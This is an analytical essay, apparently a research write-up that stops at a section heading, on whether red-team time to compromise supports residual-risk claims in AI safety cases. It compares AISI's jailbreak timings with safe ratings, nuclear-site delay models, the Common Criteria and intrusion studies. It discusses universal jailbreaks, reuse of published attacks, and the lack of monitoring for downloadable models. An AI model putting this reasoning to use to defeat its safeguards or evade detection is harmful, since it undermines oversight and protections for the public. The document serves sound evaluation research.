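# Red-team time to compromise as evidence of residual risk in safety cases

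## What is time to compromise, and what is it meant to prove?

Time to compromise is the working time an attacker spends on a system before a defined security failure occurs. Owners of computer networks, and more recently developers of AI models, measure it by having people attack their systems. They treat a long time as evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gives a recent example in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's protections against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a model released six months later. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The attack did take about forty times as long, but how far the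 chance of harm fell depends on who would attack the model outside the test and how long they would keep trying.

### The terms of the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. A safety case begins with a claim, for instance that an AI assistant adds less than a stated amount to expected yearly damage. A report that testers needed seven hours to compromise the assistant is evidence, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the older tradition of safety engineering, criticize one AI safety case for resting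 a claim directly on evidence with no argument in between. It is easy to make the same mistake with attack times, because a large number of hours looks like a measure of safety even without an argument.

The claim concerns residual risk, the expected harm that remains after safeguards are in place. A safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help from an AI model, such as trained refusal, a classifier that screens requests, or an account ban. If safeguards stop nineteen of every twenty harmful requests, the residual risk is the harm expected from the one that gets through. Some residual risk always remains. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a practice in which a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

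A red team is a group of people or programs that attack a system with its owner's consent to find out how it fails. For example, a developer might pay contractors to extract forbidden answers from its chatbot. Red teams often look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable way around a model's safeguards that works on nearly all harmful requests of a given kind. A trick that yields only one forbidden answer is an ordinary jailbreak.

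Time to compromise is a random variable, because the same team attacking the same system could succeed in the first hour or fail for a week. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) therefore describes the time T by its distribution, the probability P(T ≤ t) that the compromise has happened by time t. Attack effort is broader than time and covers everything an attack consumes, including skill, money, equipment and access. Ten hours of work with a rented supercomputer therefore counts as much more effort than ten hours with a laptop.

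When a test ends before any compromise, the result is a censored time, which gives only a lower limit. If a team stops after forty hours without a compromise, T exceeded forty hours in that attempt. Testers can also report a lower limit in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models within the scope of their tests, and estimates that finding one, if one exists, would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* (2015) gives the usual definition of mean time to breach, which is the red team's total time divided by the number of breaches. This average is undefined if every test is censored, because the number of breaches is zero.

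### Four steps from hours to harm

The inference from a red-team time to a low residual risk runs as follows:

1. The testers needed time t to compromise the system.
2. Real attackers need at least as long.
3. Few real attackers will spend that long, or the defender will stop them first.
4. So the expected harm is below the threshold that the safety case sets.

Each step needs its own support. The first holds only for the safeguards the testers faced and the requests they tried, even though it looks like plain measurement. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through the whole argument for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They ask for separate evidence that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones and that the test requests resemble what a misuser would ask.

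The second step compares red teamers with novice attackers. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Clymer and colleagues want red teamers to be more competent on average than individual novices, with at least comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. This comparison doesn't account for unskilled attackers who copy or buy someone else's method, so the hypothetical developer's red team also searches the internet and may buy jailbreaks on the dark web.

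*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) gives the two standard reasons for the third step. Attackers are less likely to pursue a target that demands more of their resources, and a longer path from the first foothold to the target gives the defender more chances to detect them. The first reason depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. If most would-be misusers lose interest within an hour, raising the time to compromise from ten minutes to seven hours stops nearly all of them. But Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. For someone who has set aside two weeks, or about eighty working hours, seven hours of preparation is a modest addition. A novice would need more than seven hours, but we can't infer how many more from an expert's time.

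The number of attackers can change with the defence. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems, that the probability of an attempt depends on the system and its controls, so a measured result holds only for the tested effort and version.

The fourth step requires the number of attempts, the damage a success would do, and an estimate of what the same people could achieve without the model. The model's uplift is the risk with the model available minus the risk without it, and Clymer and colleagues express it as expected damage. A short attack time can also exaggerate the danger. AISI cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance does not capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice.

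Time to compromise is better evidence when it is used to compare systems. In *A Survey on Security Metrics*, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) describe comparing two systems by their "penetration resistance", the person-days or money that the same red team needs to get into each, and warn that the result is relative to that team. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is therefore decent evidence that AISI's experts found the later model harder to break. However, the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that covers the same two results, called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

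### What security took from reliability engineering

The idea of timing an attack has its model in reliability engineering, where time to failure is the basic measure. A reliability engineer describes a pump or a program by the probability that it will run without failure for a stated period, which is more useful to a buyer than a list of its design features. Computer security in the early 1990s had mostly the list. The Orange Book, a grading scheme of the US Department of Defense, ranked systems by factors likely to make them secure. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that nobody could tell from the grades whether the higher-ranked of two systems was more secure in operation. They proposed to measure how a system behaves under attack, and drew up a set of counterparts:

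| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| Failure | Security breach |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Usage environment | The population of attackers and their behaviour, together with normal use |
| Time to failure | Effort to breach |

The last row is not a direct translation. In reliability, time stands for load because a program that runs longer receives more inputs. Even there, engineers may count the demands on a nuclear reactor's protection system instead of the days it runs. But a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without an intentional breach, so its age is no evidence that it can resist attack. Littlewood and colleagues therefore replace time with the attacker's effort. Effort can include what an attacker learns by practising on an entirely different system. It also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. With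 a Trojan horse, which is hostile code planted during development, the attacker does nearly all the work before the system goes into service.

Let E be the effort that the next breach requires. Littlewood and colleagues define the security function R(e) = P(E > e), the probability that the system withstands effort e, and the hazard rate h(e) = f(e)/R(e), where f is the probability density of E. When effort is measured only as time, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of attack time that an attack succeeds now, given that it has not succeeded yet. Someone guessing a four-digit code without repeating guesses has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first try. After 9,000 failures, the chance on the next try is 1 in 1,000, so the hazard has risen tenfold.

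The simplest assumption in reliability is a constant hazard λ, which gives R(e) = exp(−λe) and a mean of 1/λ. It is plausible for a program that receives a steady stream of inputs that nobody chose to cause failures. Even this simple assumption weakens step two when applied to attacks. Suppose the mean were seven hours. An attacker exactly as good as the testers would have a 13% chance of success within the first hour. If ten such attackers worked independently for an hour each, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76%. In this model, that chance depends only on the attackers' total effort, not on how they divide it. Littlewood and colleagues call the model's assumptions "very naïve", because real attackers talk to each other and tend to try the same things. They leave open what should replace the model.

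When a person chooses the inputs, the hazard need not stay constant. Attackers are likely to try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the hazard as those ideas fail, but they also learn from their failures, which raises it. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel out, making a constant rate a fair approximation, but they regarded this as a question for experiment. The answer affects how a censored result should be read. If the hazard is falling, a break is less likely in the hour after forty fruitless ones than it was in the first hour, but if the hazard is rising, the testers may have stopped just short of a break.

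Other difficulties are harder to represent with a curve. A reliability engineer can in principle list every input a program might meet, but an attacker may invent something that neither side imagined at the start. The set of possible attacks therefore grows as the work goes on, and there is never the fixed pattern of use that a reliability estimate depends on. The owner and the attacker also know different things, and the owner never sees some breaches. R(e) might level off above zero as effort grows without limit, in which case there is some chance that no amount of work will ever break the system. AISI's experience gives little reason to expect this of AI safeguards, since it reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

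Littlewood and colleagues also advised starting with systems that had modest security requirements, because only these would be breached often enough to study and attempts to evaluate ultra-high reliability in software had been notably unsuccessful. Safety cases for AI models with dangerous capabilities involve far more demanding requirements, since even a single successful attack may be intolerable. In a later paper, *On measurement of operational security*, Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues describe a pilot experiment to judge whether researchers could collect the necessary measurements.

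### Three events that can stop the clock

A red-team time also depends on which event ends it. Time to first break runs until any single failure, such as one forbidden answer. It can be close to zero even for a model with strong protection elsewhere. AISI found that some malicious requests got a direct answer without any jailbreak. Time to a reusable break runs until the attacker has a method that works on new requests, as in AISI's seven-hour figure. Time to actual harm runs until somebody suffers damage, and a test of safeguards does not measure it.

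Network security has a similar distinction. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes compromise graphs, a 2006 method that estimates the time for each phase of an intrusion: target recognition, perimeter breach, penetration, privilege escalation and damage. An attacker who is already well inside the network can still have most of the work left to do.

Littlewood and colleagues noticed that some vulnerabilities, once exploited, allow many more breaches with little effort. A universal jailbreak is reusable in this way. One person spends seven hours finding it, and if that person publishes the method, later users may need only minutes. Step two of the inference then fails for those users, even though the original measurement was correct.

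Even after a compromise, the defender can still protect the public if the time to harm is longer than its response time, which is how long it needs to notice the compromise and stop it or its effects. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their illustrative example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, and the developer allows itself one month to react. The developer could then accept a fairly short time to a reusable break, provided that it learns of the break and repairs the safeguards or restricts access in time. Clymer and colleagues concede that one month is too slow if a jailbreak lets a user cause large-scale harm within days. They also find this kind of safety case difficult to justify where a few requests are enough for significant harm. In those cases, the time to the first break may account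 for nearly all of an attacker's delay.

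## How do safes, guarded sites and product certificates use attack time?

A safe's burglary rating gives the time it must resist attack under specified conditions. In the United States the usual standard is UL 687, and Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) sets out its classes, among them TL-15 and TL-30. TL stands for tool. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the number is the minutes of "net working time" the safe must withstand, counted only while a tool is touching the safe. A burglar who stops to change drill bits or listen for footsteps could therefore be in the building for an hour but complete only fifteen minutes of net working time.

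*UL Rated Safes*, by the manufacturer American Security Safes, explains that two people carry out every TL test. For TL-15, they use common mechanical and electrical hand tools. They succeed if they open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* gives the same definition of success for TL-30.

The fifteen or thirty minutes therefore apply to one side of the safe. A buyer worried about the back and sides needs a TL-15X6 or TL-30X6, for which testers also attack the body, and one worried about cutting torches needs the TRTL-30 class. For the body of an ordinary TL-15 safe, Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings* lists a construction rule (walls equivalent to an inch of steel) instead of an attack time. The safe must also weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, because a thief who can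 take it away can work on it for as long as he likes.

### Resistance units

The European standard EN 1143-1 also weights the time by the tools. Malaysia adopted the 2012 text with minor changes, and Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) defines one resistance unit as the resistance that results from one minute's use of a tool with a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0. The score for an attack is

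V = c × Σt + ΣBV

where Σt is the total working time in minutes, c is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and ΣBV is the sum of the tools' basic values. The coefficient runs from 5 to 35 units a minute and reflects noise, smoke and anything else that makes a burglar more likely to be noticed. The basic value reflects the trouble of getting the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. Ten minutes with a small hand tool (coefficient 5, basic value 0) score 50 units. Ten minutes with a powerful electric tool (coefficient 10, basic value 25) score 125.

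Each grade has one threshold for partial access and another for complete access. For partial access, the testers must pass a test block, for instance a cylinder 125 mm across, through the hole they have made. For complete access, they must pass a cylinder 350 mm across or open the door. A grade I safe must reach 30 units for partial access and 50 for complete access. Grade V requires 180 and 270, and grade X requires 900 and 1,350. According to Standards Malaysia, an international bank generally needs grade V. With the electric tool above, 270 units correspond to 24.5 minutes of contact, much less time than a bank is closed over a weekend. Safes of grade III and above must have a provision for connecting an alarm.

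The testers know much more than most burglars. They study the manufacturer's drawings and may make exploratory attacks. They then choose the tools and the point of attack that they expect to give the lowest score. They also switch off optional features, such as time locks, that could raise the score. Standards Malaysia notes that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test. This supports step two of the inference from red-team time to risk, that real attackers need at least as long as the testers.

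The grade does not cover every method of attack. Testers may not pick or manipulate the lock, because laboratories classify locks under a separate standard, and they use explosives or gas only if the manufacturer applies for an extra designation. For a free-standing safe, the grade can rest on just two attempts, one at partial access and one at complete access, although testers make more if some part of the safe looks weaker. The team may stop an attempt once it has passed the required score, so some of the times are censored. Nobody estimates a distribution, and Standards Malaysia acknowledges that results depend on the team's skill.

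Two or three attacks are tolerable evidence for a safe because steel and concrete behave much the same in every safe of the same design. The insurer can also limit the loss by capping the value of what the owner keeps inside. In the UK insurance ratings that Standards Malaysia reproduces, the recommended value of the contents is about 24 times as much for a grade VI safe as for a grade 0 safe. An AI developer has no such limit on the loss and has to estimate it from the model's uplift.

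### Delay and response at a guarded site

A safe delays intruders, which is useful only if somebody comes to stop them. In the 1970s Sandia Laboratories, a US government weapons and energy laboratory, developed Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI), a method for nuclear sites. In *EASI*, Bennett (1977) presented a version simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It calculates the probability of interruption, the chance that the guards arrive before the intruders finish.

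*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) states the rule behind the method, which is that the alarm must reach the guards while the intruder still needs at least as much time to finish as the guards need to arrive. Anything the intruder does before reaching the first sensor has no effect on the result, so a fence that takes ten minutes to cut adds nothing if nobody notices the cutting.

Suppose three layers delay an intruder by 60, 90 and 120 seconds, with a sensor at the start of each, and the guards need 180 seconds to arrive. An alarm at the first sensor leaves 270 seconds and an alarm at the second leaves 210, so in both cases the guards arrive in time. An alarm at the third leaves 120 seconds, so they arrive a minute late. If each sensor independently detects the intruder half the time, the first two both miss him in 25% of attempts, and the guards have a 75% chance of interrupting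 him. A perfect third sensor would not change this figure. The second sensor is the critical detection point, Sandia's analysts' term for the last place where detection still leaves enough time.

The result depends on how fast the intruder works. If he works 20% faster than the designers expected, an alarm at the second sensor leaves only 168 seconds, and the chance of interruption drops from 75% to 50%. If he needs half the expected time, the whole route takes 135 seconds and the guards always arrive too late. At a site where the guards needed only 30 seconds, halving his time would gain him nothing, because an alarm at any of the three sensors would still leave at least 60 seconds.

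EASI itself treats the times as random. For a single sensor,

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R|A)

where P(D) is the chance of detection, P(C) is the chance that the message gets through to the guards, and P(R|A) is the chance that they arrive in time after an alarm. Let μ be the mean delay remaining minus the mean response time, and let σ be the standard deviation of that difference. Sasser gives an approximation that is equivalent to

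P(R|A) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7μ/σ))

With several sensors, the analyst multiplies each sensor's contribution by the chance that no earlier one raised the alarm, and adds the results. If every time in the example has a standard deviation of 30% of its mean and messages always get through, P(R|A) is 0.892, 0.674 and 0.172 at the three sensors. The chance of interruption is then about 64% instead of 75%, even though the average times are the same. The third sensor now helps a little, because the guards are sometimes quick and the intruder sometimes slow, but this gain is smaller than the drop in the first two sensors' contributions.

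A Sandia training exercise, *Path Analysis* (2011), uses spreads of about this size for a sabotage attempt at a reactor site. If the guards take 146 seconds on average to respond, their chance of interrupting the attempt is 0.54. Cutting that time to 90 seconds raises the chance to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it further to 0.99. A vibration sensor then added to the inner fence doesn't change that figure. The same two minutes of delay would have had almost no effect if placed before the first useful sensor.

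Guards who interrupt an attack may not defeat the intruders. Sasser assumes that the guards who arrive can at least delay the intruders until more guards come, and *Path Analysis* multiplies the chance of interruption by a separate chance of neutralization. EASI also examines only one route at a time, and Sasser says that it does not identify which routes to examine. Later training software, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, searches a diagram of the site for the routes with the lowest chance of interruption. It cannot find a route, such as a tunnel, that is missing from the diagram.

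The delay times are weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013) report in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* that measured delay data is often sparse and rarely good enough for classical statistics. Analysts have therefore traditionally added up single worst-case times for a very capable intruder. Rivera and colleagues consider many of these times unrealistic and say these have led to defences that some sites cannot afford. They propose combining the few test results with expert judgement in a probability distribution for the whole route, and allowing for fatigue, stress and the intruder's skill.

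EASI's assumption that task times are independent also looks doubtful when the uncertainty is about the attacker. A team with better tools than expected will probably be faster at several barriers, so the delays shrink together and the total delay varies more than the formula predicts.

### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

Software and electronic products, such as operating systems and firewalls, can be certified under an international standard called the Common Criteria. A licensed laboratory examines the product and a national body certifies the result. Evaluators use a manual called the Common Methodology to rate an attack's "attack potential" by adding up points for five factors, one of which is elapsed time. Smart cards and similar devices have a separate table of points, but the general one is as follows.

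| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
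| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness and developing the method as well as carrying out the attack, so it is much broader than the tool-contact time measured in a safe test. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many samples the attack uses up. It counts as easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and uses fewer than ten samples.

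The total for a product's easiest attack determines which attackers the product can resist. If the total is 9 or less, even an attacker with "Basic" potential can carry out the attack, and the product has no rating. A product with a total of 10 to 13 resists Basic attackers. It also resists "Enhanced-Basic" attackers at 14 to 19, "Moderate" attackers at 20 to 24, and "High" attackers at 25 or more.

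Suppose an expert needs three weeks to break into a network device (4 points for time and 6 for expertise). She uses internal design documents that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement (3), has the device on her bench for an afternoon (1), and needs a specialized analyser (4). The attack scores 18, so the device resists this attack from Enhanced-Basic attackers. Now suppose she publishes a script that carries out the whole attack from an ordinary laptop. A layman can run it within a day, with public knowledge and standard equipment. Only the point for access remains, so the score falls to 1 even though the device hasn't changed.

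Under the Common Criteria table, a product cannot earn the higher ratings through attack time alone. An attack that takes a layman more than six months, with unlimited access, public information and ordinary equipment, scores 19, one point short of the range for resistance to Moderate attackers. AISI's ten minutes and seven hours both fall within the first day, so the forty-fold increase would add no points. The table has coarse bands and was not designed for AI safeguards, but it is a fair indication that evaluators of other products see little protection in a delay of less than a day.

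The points also do not represent probabilities. A score of 18 does not measure how often anyone will try the attack or how much damage a successful one would do. The Common Criteria allow a certified product to contain "residual vulnerabilities", which only an attacker with more attack potential than the chosen level could exploit. The certificate covers only attackers up to that level, and the owner has to decide whether to expect more capable ones.

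### What software has in common with a safe

*Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021), from the US-based standards organization ASTM, defines the threat in a timed break-in by the tools, the number of aggressors and the sophistication of the attack. Safe ratings fix all three, at least roughly. The Common Criteria similarly use bands of expertise and equipment. EASI also requires a figure for the guards' response.

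A software test can meet the conditions that concern measurement, and meeting them is no harder for a chatbot than for a safe. A red team can decide beforehand what counts as a breach, log its working hours, and record who took part and which tools and documents they had. It can also give its testers inside information, as the safe laboratories do, so they have an advantage over outsiders.

Real attacks on a safe resemble the test conditions more closely than real attacks on an AI model do. Only a few people can work at a safe door at once, and heavy tools are awkward to carry and noisy to use, so real burglars face something close to the test conditions. A thousand people can attack an online AI model at once from home. An attack program has no weight, makes no noise and costs almost nothing to copy, so the considerations behind EN 1143-1's tool coefficients and basic values mostly no longer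 apply. A burglar who has cut open one grade V safe must start again on the next, while a method that defeats one copy of a program usually defeats every identical copy. The list of attack routes is also less complete for an AI model, because a building has a limited number of walls and doors, but nobody can list everything a user might type.

Whether software meets the condition about response depends on where it runs. When a developer runs the model on its own computers, its monitoring systems can serve as sensors, and its staff can ban accounts or change the safeguards. As in EASI, the test is then whether the misuser's remaining work after detection would take longer than the developer's response plan. Hours the misuser spends before anything looks suspicious should not be counted, even if they made up a large part of the red team's total.

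A model that users can download and run has no sensors that its developer controls. P(D) is therefore zero, and so is the chance of interruption, even if the safeguards take months to remove. A safety case for such a model can't rely on the defender responding during the delay, so a long attack time helps only if attackers give up.

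## What have studies of computer intrusions found about attack times?

Computer-security researchers have calculated many attack times but measured few. System owners usually run red-team exercises to find weaknesses they can repair. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* reports that the research literature on red teaming and penetration testing lists weaknesses but does not quantify security. The measured times come mainly from student experiments, training exercises and records of past intrusions.

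### Students attacking a real system

Littlewood and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether attackers succeed at a constant rate. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) offered an early answer in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, using data from experiments in which undergraduates at Chalmers University in Sweden attacked a computer system. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), describes one of these experiments, in which the researchers continuously recorded the students' attacks on a distributed system.

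Jonsson and Olovsson proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, the attackers know little about the system and seldom succeed, and the companion paper attributes any breach at this stage to luck. In the standard attack phase, they use known methods, and their chance of success is considerably higher. Once those methods run out, they enter the innovative phase, where they must invent new ones and their chance of success is low again.

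Within the standard phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, so the hazard rate was roughly constant. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that traditional reliability modelling methods could apply to security.

This result describes the gaps between successive breaches by attackers who already know the system, but a safety case usually depends on the time to the first serious breach, which includes the learning phase. Suppose attackers spend 20 hours learning without any success and then need 4 hours on average to break in. Their mean time to a first breach is 24 hours, compared with 4 hours for attackers who already know the system. An analyst who assumed an exponential distribution with a mean of 24 hours would predict a 57% chance of a breach during the first 20 hours, when the true chance is zero. After 20 hours, the analyst's estimate of the hazard would be a sixth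 of its true value.

The phases also make a censored time harder to interpret. A team that has failed for forty hours may still be learning, or it may have tried every known method. The hours alone don't show which, but a log of what the team tried might.

The attackers in the Chalmers experiments were students, not professionals. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, cite the experiments as showing that a team of two needed an average of about 4 hours per compromise. They could not tell whether this was the team's combined time or the time each member spent, which would make it 8 hours of work.

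### Work factor in the DARPA experiments

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for experiments with more experienced attackers. In *Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance* (2000), Schudel and Wood drew on several of its red-team experiments to propose measuring security by "adversary work factor", the effort an adversary must spend to reach a goal. They hypothesized that this measure could help compare the strengths and weaknesses of systems. Sandia, the laboratory that developed EASI, later used a similar idea in *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008), which defines attack-based metrics by the capabilities and commitment that a successful attack requires.

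A natural way to measure a defence's effect on work factor is to have a red team attack a system with and without it. But a team that attacks the undefended version first will already have learned much of what it needs, so its second attack may be quicker than if it had started with the defended version. Using a different team for each version avoids this problem, but the teams will differ in skill. With only a few teams, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether an attack was slow because the defence was strong or because the team was weak.

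### Calculating effort from a graph of privileges

If attackers are scarce, an analyst can try to calculate the effort an attack would take from the system's configuration. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche did this with a privilege graph in *Experimenting with Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security* (1999). Each node in the graph is a set of access rights, and each arrow is a weakness that lets someone with one set obtain another. For instance, an easily guessed password is an arrow from an outsider's rights to the account owner's rights. *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics using Attack Graphs* traces this kind of graph to work by Dacier and colleagues in 1994 and counts it among the earliest mathematical models of a system's security.

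The analyst gives each arrow a success rate λ, so that using that weakness takes an average effort of 1/λ. If the effort for each arrow is exponentially distributed, the mean effort to security failure from node i is

E(i) = 1/Λ(i) + Σ [λ(i,j)/Λ(i)] × E(j)

where Λ(i) is the sum of the rates of all arrows leaving i, and E is zero at the target. The first term is the average wait until any of the available attacks succeeds. The second is the average effort still needed from wherever that attack leads.

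Suppose an outsider needs an average of 10 hours of effort to reach the target directly. A new weakness then lets her into an ordinary user's account in an average of 1 hour, but reaching the target from there takes another 100 hours. The formula now gives 92 hours, so adding a weakness makes the system appear nine times more secure. This happens because the attacker usually gets into the account first and then forgets the direct route. If she remembers it and keeps trying both, the average is 9.2 hours, slightly less than before. Ortalo and colleagues considered attackers both with and without this memory.

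They used their tools to monitor a large working system for nearly two years and showed that an administrator could track how the calculated effort changed with the system's configuration. The tools examined weaknesses and timed no attackers, so this work did not show that an attacker would need the calculated number of hours.

McQueen and colleagues object that the privilege-graph method models vulnerabilities at such a low level that the graph for a realistic system becomes unmanageably large. They also object that an intelligent adversary need not choose each step without regard to the past, as a Markov chain does. Researchers have since developed many other graphs of attacks. Wachter (2023), in *Graph Models for Cybersecurity*, examined 70 types and found that problems identified in a 2005 survey remained partly unresolved, including how the methods scale to large networks and how analysts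 obtain the information they need.

### A time built from assumptions

McQueen and colleagues wanted a time to compromise for each component of a network without analysing every weakness in detail. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on the control systems that operate industrial equipment. Their model needs only the number of known vulnerabilities on a component and the attacker's skill level. It distinguishes three situations:

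- **The attacker has a working exploit** (a program or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability) for one of the component's known vulnerabilities. The compromise takes one day on average.
- **The component has known vulnerabilities, but the attacker has no exploit ready.** She picks one vulnerability after another and looks for an exploit or writes one, at 5.8 days per try.
- **None of the known vulnerabilities is any use to her.** She waits for a new one or searches for it herself.

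Let V be the number of known vulnerabilities on the component and m the number of exploits the attacker has ready. The chance that one of them fits is

P₁ = 1 − exp(−Vm/9447)

where 9,447 is the number of known vulnerabilities in a public database at the time. The expected time to compromise is then

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the mean times in the three situations and u is the chance that all the known vulnerabilities prove useless to her.

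McQueen and colleagues applied the model to a small industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade reduced the number of known vulnerabilities on the weakest component from 19 to 11. They charted these results for that component:

| Skill level | Exploits ready | Vulnerabilities the attacker can use | Days before upgrade | Days after upgrade | Days with no known vulnerabilities |
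|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 15% | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 150 | 30% | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 250 | 55% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 450 | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

With 19 vulnerabilities and 450 exploits, P₁ is 0.60. The expert can use any known vulnerability, so u is zero and the first try always works. The expert's expected time is therefore 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

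Nobody timed an attack on this system to obtain these figures, and several of the inputs are guesses. The novice's 50 exploits come from a public website that offered 50 easy ones, and the larger numbers assume that the count grows exponentially with skill. The percentages in the third column come from one expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities. The one-day average for a ready exploit is a compromise between the students' 4 hours and a security writer's remark that preparing an attack takes a few days. McQueen and colleagues chose it "somewhat arbitrarily", and they state that they had not validated the resulting times.

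The last column shows that the calculation uses little information about the system. For any component with no known vulnerabilities, the model's estimate is that an expert needs 21 days to compromise it, however well it was designed. McQueen and colleagues get this figure by assuming that the attacker arrives halfway through the average 30.4-day gap between new vulnerabilities, then adding 5.8 days for an exploit. But they also assume that vulnerabilities appear at a constant rate, which makes the average wait the full 30.4 days whenever the attacker arrives. The estimate should therefore be about 36 days.

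For novices, the printed formula gives about 34 days before the upgrade and 51 after it, well below the charted 55.5 and 79.1. There were no measured attack times to show which pair was closer to the truth.

Leversage and Byres built on this work in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008). They divide an attack on a whole network into states, estimate the time an attacker of a given skill spends in each, and combine these times along the possible attack paths. They present the result as a way to compare systems, an idea borrowed from physical security, where ratings let buyers compare safes. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt later updated the original definition for industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. More states or newer vulnerability data can make such an estimate more detailed, but it remains untested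 until someone compares it with real attacks.

### Are attack times exponential?

The exponential distribution is convenient because its mean determines it completely. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, Holm (2014) tested it against every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. A log-normal distribution fit the time between intrusions significantly better than the exponential did, and a Pareto distribution fit the time to the first intrusion significantly better. Both have longer tails than the exponential, so some computers go without an intrusion for far longer than an exponential model would predict.

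Holm's data may be consistent with the Chalmers result. The students attacked one system, while Holm combined a very large number of computers that presumably differed in users, software and exposure. Suppose half of a group of computers have a mean time to compromise of 10 days and half have a mean of 1,000 days, with a constant hazard for each computer. The group's mean is 505 days, and an exponential distribution with that mean predicts that 2% of the computers will be compromised within 10 days, but 32% will be. The group's hazard then drops sharply, because the weak computers tend to be compromised first, leaving mostly strong ones. One form of the Pareto distribution arises this way, when each computer has a constant hazard and the hazards follow a gamma distribution across the group.

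A safety case could therefore use an exponential distribution for one team attacking one system and still be badly wrong about a mixed population. If many people attack at once, the error matters most at short times.

Holm also found that the time to compromise a computer tended to decrease as intrusions accumulated, although one would expect it to increase if owners repaired the weakness each time. The decrease could occur because intruders leave themselves a way back in, or because careless users' computers appear in the data repeatedly.

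These times also measure something different from a red team's working hours. Holm measured calendar time, including days when nobody attacked, and counted only detected intrusions. Breach investigators often start timing at the attacker's first action. Dark Reading's *Attacker Dwell Time Still Too Long, Research Shows* reports data from the telecommunications company Verizon, in which 87% of compromises took minutes or less from that point. This figure excludes the attackers' preparation time, which Verizon could not determine, so it is compatible with the students' hours, much of which went into similar preparation. In the same data, 68% of compromises took months or years to discover, so a few more hours of resistance would have given most of those defenders no useful chance to respond.

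*A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* criticizes earlier models for assuming that attacks are independent and that the times between them are exponentially distributed, and it tries to relax these assumptions. In its model, attacks depend on one another because the number of compromised neighbours around a computer affects both how often attacks arrive and how powerful they are. This is more realistic for a network where one infected machine attacks the next. However, the model requires more information about the attackers, and the paper leaves estimating the model's parameters for real networks to other research.

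### Verendel's criticism

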